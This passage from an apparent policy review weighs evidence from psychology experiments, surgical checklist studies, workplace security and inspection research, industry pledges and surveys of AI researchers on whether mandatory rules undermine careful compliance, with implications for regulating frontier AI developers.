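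These results complicate the idea that people resist more when a freedom matters more to them. Frequent drivers, who had the most to lose, were the most hostile to the uncertain speed limit but also the most willing to embrace the certain one. If evaluation teams behave similarly, the teams that care most about deciding when to release a model would object most strongly to a bill that takes this decision away, but might also do the most to reconcile themselves to it once it became law. However, the researchers did not assign students to drive often, so frequent drivers may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to how much the freedom mattered to them.

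The experiments were also small. With about 25 students in each group, the first experiment could reliably detect only effects about twice as large as the average effect of forceful wording. Both experiments measured attitudes, so they don't show whether people who came to like a rule would also have followed it.

The Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) summarises seven studies by Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm that provide better evidence on timing. The researchers began with representative surveys on real restrictions, including workplace smoking bans in several European countries, American seatbelt laws and Dutch speed limits. They then ran experiments in Britain and Germany on measures such as a vaccine mandate and taxes on meat and alcohol. Half the participants gave their view of a measure that was about to begin, and the other half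 gave their view of one they were told had been in place for a year. Reactance was much stronger before a measure began than afterwards, whatever people thought about the issue.

Granulo and his colleagues attribute this to a shift in attention. Before a rule begins, people think about what they personally will lose, and once it is in place they pay more attention to what society gains. In one experiment, participants who read about the benefits to society beforehand were much less inclined to reject a measure. If this explanation is right, a regulator could reduce early opposition by explaining what a mandatory test is meant to prevent. Making clear that the test will definitely be introduced would work better if Laurin and colleagues are right.

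The two explanations also predict different reactions to a law that nobody enforces. Laurin and colleagues count a restriction as uncertain if it has yet to pass, is hard to enforce, or is at risk of repeal. On their account, staff could resent a testing law for years if they doubted that a regulator would ever check, whereas the attention account predicts that they would get used to it anyway.

### The hidden costs of control

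Stating an attitude is free, so it helps to look at what people do when their choices cost them money. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) had participants play a game in pairs. One player, the agent, starts with 120 points and decides how many to give to the other, the principal, who receives double that amount. Before the agent decides, the principal can either require a minimum or leave the choice open. The agent stands for an employee, the gift for effort, and the minimum for a rule against doing almost nothing.

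Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, summarised the original results before trying to reproduce them. The main experiment had 418 participants, divided among three versions with different minimums:

| Minimum the principal could require | Participants | How most agents reacted | Effect on the average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 140 | Gave less under the minimum | Significantly lower |
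| 10 points | 144 | Gave less under the minimum | Significantly lower |
| 20 points | 134 | About as many gave more as gave less | No significant difference |

Requiring 5 or 10 points therefore cost the principals money on average. A clear majority of principals left the choice open, apparently because they expected this loss. Most of the agents who gave less under a minimum said they saw it as a sign of distrust.

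If the minimum is 10, a selfish agent who would have given nothing has to give 10, and the principal gains 20 points. A more generous agent who would have given 30 takes offence and gives 15, so the principal loses 30 points. The rule's overall effect depends on how many agents of each kind there are. A higher minimum gets more from selfish agents, which would explain why a minimum of 20 did no significant harm.

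The result has not held up consistently. Ploner and colleagues used the original software to repeat the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 on 364 students in Jena and Trento. Agents reacted much less strongly to control, and the loss from offended agents rarely outweighed the gain from selfish ones. Ploner and colleagues concluded that the original result probably reflected the particular students who took part. Other researchers have reproduced the hidden cost, but in one variant of the game it disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. That may be encouraging for rules that bind everyone, but a two-player game is very different from an industry.

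Ploner and colleagues also gave their students a questionnaire about imaginary workplaces. The students said they would be significantly less motivated under a controlling employer, even though control had barely affected what most of them did in the game. Participants in the original study had given similar answers. When another 228 students played for a flat fee, so that their choices did not affect their pay, control did backfire. People apparently act on their dislike of control more when doing so costs them nothing. An engineer who tells a researcher that a mandatory test would destroy her motivation may be sincere and still run the test as carefully as before.

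One version of the original experiment is especially relevant to regulation because the minimum of 10 applied automatically and the principal had no say. The negative effect disappeared in this version. Agents seem to have objected to the principal's decision to control them, not to the minimum itself.

If so, a manager's own testing requirement could damage an evaluation team's goodwill more than the same requirement in a law, because the team wouldn't see the law as a sign of its manager's distrust. That would contradict the common assumption that people accept rules more readily from their employer than from a government. But legislators choose to pass laws, whereas nobody in the experiment chose the automatic minimum. Engineers who think a government passed a law because it distrusts their industry might react much as the offended agents did.

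### Managers who read about AI regulation

Some experiments have dealt with AI rules directly. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, surveyed 1,245 managers at American businesses with at least 50 employees, in health care, transport and retail. All of them read a short passage about the spread of AI. For the control group, it went on to mention concerns such as safety, bias and privacy but said nothing about law. The other managers read about one of the following:

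- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made large firms disclose how their AI systems work and what effects they have
- the federal agency that oversees their own industry
- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights
- California's data privacy law

The managers then estimated how many business processes they would use AI in over the following year, from zero to ten or more. The average was 3.4. Reading about the general bill lowered the number by 0.55, or about 16%, and reading about existing law lowered it by at least as much. The passages about industry agencies had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Reading about the privacy law had a significant effect only after the researchers adjusted for many differences between managers and firms.

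Managers seemed to mind broad rules more than narrow ones, but the results can't show whether a rule's scope makes a difference, because they average responses to a lenient regulator and a strict one. Transport managers read about an agency that issued voluntary guidance and wanted to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles, while health-care managers read about one that would examine AI products before they reached the market.

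The response to existing law is harder to explain as reactance, since reminding managers of laws that already applied to them took away no freedom. Lee and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty about how those laws apply to AI. Managers who are reminded that their company could be sued over a hiring algorithm have good reason to hesitate, whatever they feel about government.

Other answers also look more like caution than defiance. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) found in the later published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, that managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, whereas reactance should have made them attach less. Reading about regulation did not significantly reduce managers' total planned spending on AI. Managers who read about the general bill moved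 about 3 percentage points of their AI budget into planning how to use the technology, mostly from training employees and buying software.

The managers may have said that safety mattered because the passage had just suggested that it should. The researchers stress in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* that they measured intentions, not behaviour. They also found a sharper trade-off between ethical concern and adoption in smaller firms, which generally have fewer resources.

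The managers mostly worked for businesses that use AI. A retailer can avoid the burden of an AI law by using less AI, but a company whose main product is an AI model cannot easily do so. The survey did not ask about lobbying or the other options such a company has.

### Developers who had to explain a diagnosis

Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested 194 graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, who were closer to the people who build AI. Most already had some experience in data science through internships, research or jobs. Their homework, which took about eight hours, concerned an imaginary device that uses AI to check photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They had to follow a written policy when writing general information about the device and an explanation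 of an individual patient's result.

In the first semester, the researchers randomly gave 124 students one of six versions of the policy. Some versions stated the requirements in one sentence, and others added a detailed list. The versions also differed in the reason they gave for the policy, if any. The students assessed their own compliance, and it did not affect their grades. Neither the detail nor the stated purpose made much difference to what the students wrote.

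In the second semester, 70 other students all received a detailed policy, and this time their grades depended on following it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement the researchers checked. For example, more students described the device's limitations, and more told users how to report misuse.

The explanations themselves hardly improved. The researchers judged that 87.7% of the explanations for patients required expertise in machine learning in the first semester, and 85.7% in the second. One student gave patients a list of numbers showing how much each pixel in the top row of the image had contributed to the result. A student who did well told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described it briefly and advised them to see an eye specialist urgently. Grading did lead more students to consider how nurses would use the device and what could go wrong.

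The comparison between semesters is weaker than the one between policy versions, because grading on compliance was not randomly assigned. The second group also knew that they were writing for nurses and patients, whereas the first had to choose their own audience. But compliance did not rise significantly for a requirement that the researchers had dropped from the second policy, which was to name the organisation responsible for the device. This supports the view that grading made the difference.

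### Unwilling or unable

People may fail to follow a rule because they don't want to or because they don't know how. A penalty should help much more with unwillingness than with inability. The students who described the device's limitations only when it counted towards their grade could presumably have done so without the threat. They had either not wanted to make the effort or not paid much attention to the policy.

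The results were different for the plain-language requirement. The policy required text that someone with an eighth-grade education could read, but only four of the explanations for patients passed a standard readability test, and no student passed on both parts of the assignment. Grading made no significant difference. Almost every student reported trouble with this requirement, and many said they did not know how to meet it. The test may have been a little harsh, since such formulas penalise long words and diabetic retinopathy is hard to explain without them. Still, the students, who had learned how to produce technical explanations of a model, had not been taught how to talk to patients.

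Some students were also unenthusiastic. One wrote that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation." The same student pointed out that software jobs don't usually require perfect English, which suggests that people may resist a task as pointless partly because they are bad at it.

Other failures don't clearly belong to either category. Even when their grades depended on it, only 20% of students met the requirement to say which personal data the device had used. Stating that it used the patient's age and gender takes no special skill. Only 47.1% explained how to report misuse or harm, and some invited users to report problems but gave no address or telephone number. Nahar and colleagues think that these students either did not understand the requirements or could not meet them. No real company made the imaginary device, so students would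 also have had to invent a contact.

Many students misjudged their own work in the first semester, claiming to have met requirements that they had plainly missed. A regulator could easily mistake the same claims from a company for deliberate minimal compliance. If it responded with larger fines, it would be punishing people for something they didn't know how to do.

An experiment could separate lack of ability from lack of willingness by varying both training and enforcement. Some developers would receive lessons in writing for patients, some would face a penalty for poor explanations, some would get both and some neither. The main problem would be ability if lessons alone led to good explanations, and willingness if the penalty alone did. If only the combination worked, the developers would have needed both the skill and a reason to use it.

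Frontier developers can afford to hire people with the skills that students lack, so they should rarely fail to explain a product in plain English. But hiring won't help if a law requires a test that nobody yet knows how to run well. A company that supported such a law but complied poorly might still look reluctant.

### Two missing experiments

None of these experiments involved staff at a frontier developer. The students had only a grade at stake and the managers had nothing, whereas an engineer who handles a mandatory test badly could delay a product or expose her employer to a fine. She may also know far more about the danger than the people who wrote the rule, which could make her more cooperative or more impatient.

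Such an experiment would be difficult to arrange. Even with only two groups, it would need about 190 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the average effect of forceful wording. That may well be more than any single company employs to test its models for dangerous capabilities, so rival developers would have to take part together. They would also have to let outsiders measure how carefully their staff work, and their lawyers might object to that.

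None of the experiments varied how many rules people already had to follow before adding another. Sensenig and Brehm's essay experiment varied how many orders students expected in the future. Nahar and colleagues compared a short policy with a long one and found that the length made little difference to compliance. However, their students faced no penalty and received all the requirements at once.

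A direct experiment would give some developers no existing requirements, some three and some six, and after a few weeks require all of them to run the same new test. The researchers would compare how carefully each group ran the new test and how many extra checks it made without being asked. Developers with fewer requirements would need other work so that all the groups were equally busy.

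## Mandatory and voluntary safety programmes in other workplaces

Some hospitals adopted the surgical safety checklist because their government required it, while hospitals elsewhere adopted it by choice. Researchers counted patient deaths before and after adoption in both settings. These counts are better evidence of a rule's effect than most laboratory experiments, which rely on questionnaires and small stakes. Studies of office security, factories and chemical plants cover topics the checklist studies leave out, including how requirements accumulate and how companies behave when nobody enforces a pledge.

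### One checklist, by choice and by order

The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check that antibiotics were given in time and count the sponges.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group. The hospitals also had unusual help, since each had a local investigator to lead the project, managers who supported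 it and a visit from the main researchers.

It is not clear why the checklist helped. The researchers tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. But at one hospital this share hardly changed (94.1% to 94.2%), and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Haynes and colleagues think the new team briefings may have contributed, but accept that staff may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. If the briefings mattered most, a mandate would be hard to enforce, because an authority can check whether a team filled in a form much more easily than whether its members listened to each other.

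From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

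Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. But these figures were self-reported, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) disputes such near-perfect rates. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Patients there were much less likely to die than before if their checklist was complete, but not if it was incomplete. Part of that difference probably arose because teams treating patients in immediate danger may not have had time to complete the checklist.

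### Did compulsion cause Ontario's result?

Urbach and colleagues suggest that inadequate use of the checklist could explain their result, but they measured patient outcomes, not how Ontario's surgeons felt about the order. Their one test of motivation doesn't support the idea that surgeons resented the order and complied only superficially. They assumed that hospitals which adopted the checklist early were keener on it, and found that these hospitals did no better than late adopters.

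Lack of skill is another possible explanation. The ministry did not require formal team training before public reporting began. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special intervention or educational programme of their own, so most staff presumably received some support beyond the form and the deadline.

The checklist may also be less effective than the first study suggested. In that study's four high-income hospitals, which are the most like Ontario's, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but that change, like Ontario's, was not statistically significant. A later review of 25 studies is titled *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, although PSNet's *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist-based surgical safety collaborative* notes that checklists have reduced deaths and complications in randomised trials. After adjustment, Ontario's results were compatible with anything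 from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher, so they don't prove that its checklists were useless.

### South Carolina's volunteers

In South Carolina, the state hospital association and Harvard researchers invited every hospital that performed surgery to join a voluntary twelve-step programme, which included adapting the checklist to local needs, testing it and coaching the teams. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), which Haynes also led, compared the 14 hospitals that completed the programme by December 2013 with 44 that did not.

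At the 14 hospitals that finished the programme, deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. At the other 44, they rose from 3.50% to 3.71%, a change that could easily be chance. The study's estimate of the difference between the groups is 22%, but the death rate at the 14 hospitals fell by only about 16%. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the small rise at the other 44.

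The comparison is weaker because the hospitals chose whether to finish the programme. Patient Safety Learning's *Scaling safety*, a summary of later research on the programme, reports that chief executives and physicians took a larger part at hospitals that implemented the checklist than at comparison hospitals. An energetic chief executive might have finished the programme and also hired better nurses or replaced old equipment, which could have reduced deaths without any checklist. Other hospitals might have dropped out because they were in trouble. According to Infection Control Today's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths* (2017), the 14 hospitals that finished performed nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, so they averaged about twice as many surgical patients as the other hospitals.

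The two groups had similar death rates and trends before the programme began, so a long-standing difference in quality is a less likely explanation. Changes that happened at the same time as the decision to take part could still be the explanation.

This study compares hospitals that completed a demanding programme with hospitals that didn't. Relias Media's *South Carolina ORs adopt surgery checklist* reports that all 61 acute-care hospitals in the state had pledged to use the checklist. Nobody forced either group, so even a perfect version of the study would not have compared voluntary and mandatory programmes.

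### A mandate with support

Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national patient safety programme. It was mandatory, but nurses or doctors led the work in each hospital and could make small changes to suit their specialty. Staff received training, and charts in the operating suites showed how often each theatre used the checklist.

In *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues examined 6.8 million hospital admissions that included an operation between 2000 and 2014. The death rate in hospital had barely changed before the programme, but then fell to 0.46% in 2014. It would have been 0.72% if the earlier trend had continued. There was no such improvement among patients who had no operation.

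| Place | How hospitals came to use the checklist | Help with introducing it | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pilot hospitals | Joined a research project | Local leaders, training, visits | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario | Required to report its use publicly | No team training required | 0.71% | 0.65% (not significant) |
| South Carolina, 14 hospitals | Completed a voluntary programme | Twelve steps, with coaching | 3.38% | 2.84% |
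| South Carolina, 44 hospitals | Did not complete it | Varied | 3.50% | 3.71% (not significant) |
| Scotland | Required by a national programme | Training and local leadership | 0.76% (2000) | 0.46% (2014) |

The rows cover different kinds of patients, so the death rates themselves are not comparable. For example, most of Ontario's operations were outpatient procedures, while South Carolina's figures cover only inpatients. Scotland's study followed patients for years, while Ontario's covered a few months in which teams may still have been getting used to the list.

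Compulsion in Scotland coincided with a large fall in deaths, which is evidence against blaming compulsion for Ontario's result. The Scottish result fits better with the view that a mandate needs people in each workplace who know how to carry it out. But the checklist was only one part of Scotland's programme. The three favourable studies also share two authors, Haynes and Atul Gawande, who led the checklist's development, and neither worked on the Ontario study. Researchers without a stake in the checklist should repeat the Scottish and South Carolina analyses.

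Making a checklist voluntary doesn't guarantee careful use either. In Colorado, the state hospital association and a medical society promoted the surgical safety checklist without a government mandate, and *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* found that compliance fell short.

### The compliance budget

Most employees have to deal with many requirements, not just one like a hospital checklist. To study what happens as requirements add up, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow computer security policies. The employees weighed the effort a policy would take against what they and the company would gain from it. Beautement and colleagues concluded that managers should treat compliance like a financial budget. An employee will put up with only so much effort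 for security, and once the demands exceed that limit, she stops complying with some of them.

Suppose a model tester will tolerate four hours of safety paperwork a week. Her company's own forms take three hours, and a new law requires another two. The total is an hour over her limit, so she will skimp on something. She may well do the legal paperwork properly, because her employer could be fined, and neglect an internal check that nobody outside the company would notice is missing. An observer could easily mistake this for crowding out.

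The compliance budget theory also gives a firmer prediction than reactance theory of what happens as demands accumulate. Reactance theory can explain either growing or fading anger. Under the compliance budget theory, each extra demand uses up some of the effort staff are willing to make, whoever makes the demand and however politely. A company's voluntary practices therefore compete with legal duties for the same effort. Cutting the time that one rule takes should improve compliance with the others even if staff have no more freedom than before, which reactance theory would not predict.

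Seventeen interviews can suggest such a limit but can't show where it lies, or whether people have one overall limit instead of judging each policy separately. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) reports on a larger set of interviews, in which 126 employees gave their reasons for breaking security policies. Conflict between security and productive work was a main theme. This supports the view that effort matters, though people who have broken a rule may also prefer to say that they were too busy.

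All of these policies were employers' rules, not laws, and staff still broke them. Moving a requirement from a statute into a company manual therefore won't necessarily make people follow it.

### Safety clutter

*Safety clutter* (Rae, Provan and colleagues, 2018) defines its title term as procedures, documents, roles and activities that organisations maintain in the name of safety but that don't contribute to the safety of the work itself. Clutter uses up people's effort. Examples include a second form that collects the same information as the first, and a precaution designed for one dangerous job that managers extend to every job.

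AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) describes a study of building companies that found two kinds of pure clutter. Some practices were based on mistaken assumptions, such as using the total number of recorded injuries to judge the risk of serious ones. Others no longer served their purpose. One safety coordinator said of a generic policy, "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now."

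The construction study also found that clutter builds up because companies find it easy to add a requirement after an accident or under outside pressure, but hard to remove one. After a serious accident, they often imposed a broad rule on work that didn't involve the same risk. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* reports a similar imbalance in other organisations, where nobody demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. A manager who removes a check may be blamed for the next accident, but adding a useless check probably carries no such risk.

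Government rules can start this process, but companies also create clutter themselves. If a frontier developer turns one legal duty into six internal forms, its staff may complain about regulation when their actual objection is to the forms. A researcher studying whether staff resist the law would have to ask about the law and the forms separately.

Pointless rules also make it harder to test whether the number of rules matters. Suppose staff at a company with thirty requirements comply less carefully than staff at a company with ten. They might have lost patience with the number of rules, or they might have noticed that half of them are pointless. Removing the pointless rules would help in both cases, but adding a useful rule at the company with ten would do much more harm if the problem is the number of rules than if it is their pointlessness.

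### Mandatory security policies

Employees might also comply better when a policy feels compulsory. In *If someone is watching, I'll do what I'm asked*, Boss, Kirsch and colleagues (2009) surveyed employees about how mandatory they thought their organisation's security policies were. Employees tended to see a policy as more mandatory if management had stated it explicitly and checked whether people followed it. Those who saw the policies as more mandatory also reported taking more precautions.

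This appears to contradict the idea that compulsion provokes resistance, but the sense of obligation may not have caused the behaviour. Conscientious employees may both pay more attention to official policies and take more precautions. The employees also reported their own precautions, and those who knew that a practice was mandatory had a reason to exaggerate how faithfully they followed it.

Lowry and Moody (2015), in *Proposing the control-reactance compliance model*, showed working professionals a memo announcing a new security policy and asked how they would respond. Those who felt more strongly that the policy was mandatory had a stronger intention to comply, while those who felt more reactance had a weaker one. A new control can therefore both strengthen and weaken the same person's intention to comply, and the result depends on which effect is larger.

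This study measured what people said they would do, not what they did after a real memo. Stated intentions may exaggerate the backlash, as the answers to Ploner and colleagues' workplace questionnaire seem to have done. They may also exaggerate compliance, because few people like to admit they plan to break a rule.

Both studies concern workplaces where the same person sets the rules, watches the staff and decides on promotions. A government has less contact with the staff. An evaluation team may experience a testing law mainly through its managers. In that case, these studies are more informative about how managers should present the law than about whether a legislature should pass it.

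### When chance chose who faced an inspector

Inspectors usually visit a workplace because something has gone wrong or someone has complained, so comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look useless or even harmful. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by randomly selecting some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) paired 409 workplaces that a government agency had randomly inspected with 409 similar, eligible ones that it had not. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or made firms more likely to close.

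This is the best evidence in this group that enforcement can improve safety, because chance determined which workplaces faced enforcement. Participants in South Carolina chose to join, so they may have differed from non-participants from the start. The outcome was also workers' compensation claims for injuries, which are harder to embellish than a hospital's report on its own checklists.

However, the study tested the effect of inspections, not of the safety law, which applied to both groups of workplaces. It also can't show whether managers or workers resented being inspected. They may have resented it and still fixed the machines. A regulator concerned mainly with injuries would consider that a good result, but resentment could still weaken precautions that inspectors don't check.

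### Industry pledges with and without a regulator

After a gas leak from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies faced demands for tougher regulation. Their American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Members had to commit to it, but for years they faced no effective penalty for ignoring the codes.

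*Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of chemical firms that belonged to Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, with those of other chemical firms, adjusting for plant size and line of business. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation.

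Self-selection therefore worked differently here than in South Carolina. The hospitals that finished the checklist programme probably had leaders who were unusually keen on it, whereas Responsible Care attracted companies with more to hide. A voluntary programme that requires a lot of its members and gives them little publicity should attract keen ones, while one that requires only a signature and offers a better reputation may attract those with more to hide. A list of signatories to AI companies' own pledges doesn't show which kind of company has signed, which makes the pledges harder to judge.

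Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to clean-air law. Some had promised to look for their own violations and report them to the federal environmental agency, which offered lower penalties in return. The researchers examined which of these plants kept their promise.

Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep their promises.

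The finding about threats fits the theory of crowding out, but regulators may have threatened plants they already distrusted, for reasons the official record didn't fully capture. The two findings are also compatible. A company under surveillance knows that someone may notice if it breaks its promise, while a threatened company may promise just enough to end the threat.

Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. If the same is true of AI, regulators should expect less from voluntary practices at the companies that worry them most than at companies that already obey the law.

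### Differences that matter for AI

The limits on people's time probably apply to AI developers as much as to office workers. Clutter may build up even faster at AI developers, because a test written for one generation of models can become obsolete when the next arrives, and someone then has to take responsibility for dropping it.

Ontario's near-perfect reports also lend weight to the complaint that the EU's AI Act relies too much on companies' own declarations.

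Surgery is an easier case in other ways, because a team can complete a checklist in minutes without losing the patient to a rival hospital. Testing a frontier model may delay its release and let a competitor launch first, so developers, unlike Ontario's hospitals, have a commercial reason to resist. The checklist studies are therefore more useful for predicting how staff will carry out a required practice than whether their employer will lobby against it. The chemical industry is a closer comparison for company conduct, because its firms compete and can save money by doing less than they promised.

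The Californian inspectors also knew much of what makes a workplace safe, including which machines need guards. AI regulators often lack comparable knowledge, and researchers still disagree about how to test a model for some dangerous capabilities. An inspector who makes a developer run a poor test more thoroughly may use up the team's time without reducing the danger.

Researchers can't count AI catastrophes the way they count deaths after surgery, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. Ontario's study covered more than 200,000 operations and still couldn't rule out a 20% reduction in the odds of death. A handful of frontier developers releasing a few models a year will never produce that many cases. Researchers would have to measure something more frequent, such as the flaws that independent testers find after a company has declared its own testing complete. A regulator could then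 randomly choose which test reports to recheck, and see whether companies test more carefully after a report is rechecked than after one isn't.

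## What AI researchers and practitioners say in surveys and interviews

Studies of nurses, office workers and factory owners are only a rough guide to how people who build AI respond to rules. Several teams have asked AI researchers what they think of regulation, and others have interviewed people whose employers have to comply with the EU's AI Act. These studies cover more relevant people, but they record opinions, which may not match behavior. In the control games described earlier, students claimed far more resentment of control than most of them acted on.

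### Safeguards now, regulation perhaps later

The closest comparison between imposed rules and developers' own measures comes from a survey about whether AI systems could have feelings. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined a system as having subjective experience if it perceives or feels things from its own perspective, for example by seeing, hearing or being in pain.

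Each person rated seven statements, chosen at random from 14, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Six of the 14 concerned what governments should do about AI systems with subjective experience, and six concerned what developers should do. Each one about governments roughly matches one about developers, and the table gives the average rating for each statement.

| Statement (governments / developers) | Researchers on governments | Researchers on developers | Public on governments | Public on developers |
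|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate now / adopt safeguards now | −0.09 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| Do so only once such systems exist or soon will | −0.10 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Never regulate / never adopt safeguards | −1.17 | −1.17 | −0.99 | −1.36 |
| Ban such systems / never build them | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.13 | 0.20 |
| Discourage them / try to avoid building them | −0.53 | −0.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Encourage them / try to build them | −0.22 | 0.06 | −0.47 | −0.35 |

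In the first row, 68% of researchers agreed that developers should adopt safeguards now, but the researchers split almost evenly on whether governments should regulate now (41% agreed and 40% disagreed). The two averages differ by 0.88, far too much to be chance. At first sight, AI researchers seem to want safety measures but not laws.

The third row makes that reading doubtful. Researchers rejected permanent inaction by governments just as firmly as permanent inaction by developers. Although 40% opposed regulating now, only 11% agreed that governments should never regulate. Most opponents therefore seem willing to accept some regulation eventually, but object to the timing or to what they expect a law to contain.

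The public also preferred safeguards to regulation, by 0.62. Reactance can't easily explain this preference, because hardly any of these people build AI and a law on AI developers wouldn't restrict them. If the preference comes from something that affects everyone, such as the wording, that probably explains much of the researchers' gap too.

The wording favours safeguards. Respondents read that the safeguards would "avoid the harms and risks" of such systems, while the statement on regulation included no purpose. People more readily agree to a measure when they are told it works.

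Researchers were also less favourable towards governments in the last row, where the government would only encourage development. The difference is small (0.28), but it suggests that some researchers would rather keep governments out of the matter even when the government would not restrict anyone.

The safeguards statement also didn't include the word "voluntary", so a researcher who wanted a law forcing every company to adopt safeguards could strongly agree that developers should adopt them. The survey therefore shows that researchers are surer about what developers ought to do than about whether governments should step in yet, but not that they prefer voluntary practices to compulsory ones. A fairer test would name a single safeguard, such as a specific pre-release test, and randomly vary whether the company, a professional body or a law requires it.

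Most of these researchers would not have been bound by either measure. About 78% worked in universities, and roughly four in ten of the academics who gave their position were doctoral students. A doctoral student in computer vision loses nothing when a law restricts what a large company may release, so her answer is an opinion on policy, much like the public's, and is weak evidence of how she would react to a rule on her own work.

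### How far an unusual subject generalises

The typical researcher in the survey put the chance that any AI system already had subjective experience at 1%, rising to 25% by 2034. A law regulating something that probably doesn't exist is easy to call premature. Support for immediate regulation could well be higher for the dangers of frontier models, such as help with cyberattacks, because companies already sell these models and researchers can test for such dangers today.

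However, support for specific safeguards could be lower. The survey did not describe the safeguards, so respondents could agree without committing to anything. A respondent might endorse unspecified precautions for a hypothetical machine and still object to a test that would delay her own model by two months.

Some respondents may have wanted to protect people, and others the AI systems themselves. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these motives. Ordinary safety concerns probably played some part, since 46% of the researchers thought that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than other systems.

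We therefore can't assume that the gap would be the same size for biological-weapons tests or incident reports. Researchers' distinction between regulating now and regulating at some point is more likely to apply there, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to machine feelings. A legislator who hears AI researchers oppose a bill should ask whether they would support a later or narrower one.

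### What larger surveys add

Regulation is less prominent in surveys about AI in general than the public debate might suggest. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They analysed responses from 4,260 people, of whom 3,718 answered this question in their own words.

Regulation was the main worry of 4.0% of the researchers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. That 4.0% includes people who feared too little regulation, too much, or bad regulation. One of them wrote of "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions". Fewer than 4% therefore worried mainly about overregulation, although researchers who worried more about another problem, such as fraud, could still strongly dislike a law.

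The same survey found that almost all researchers thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. This suggests they accept some role for regulators, but the statement is easy to agree with because it leaves open what regulators should do after considering those effects and what that should cost.

An earlier account of the survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), reports as a main finding that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely. That disagreement matters for attitudes to law. Two engineers may care equally about patients, but if one thinks the hospital using a model should answer for its mistakes and the other thinks the company that built it should, the first will oppose a duty on developers that the second supports.

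The American polling organisation Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts alongside the public. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public but also wanted more regulation. Respondents to the other survey were evenly split on regulating machines with feelings. This difference is consistent with the view that the strangeness of the subject lowered support for immediate action, but the comparison is loose because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

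Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* also reports that experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. People who distrust companies have a reason to want them regulated, so a sample made up mostly of academics may overstate how much regulation people inside AI companies would welcome.

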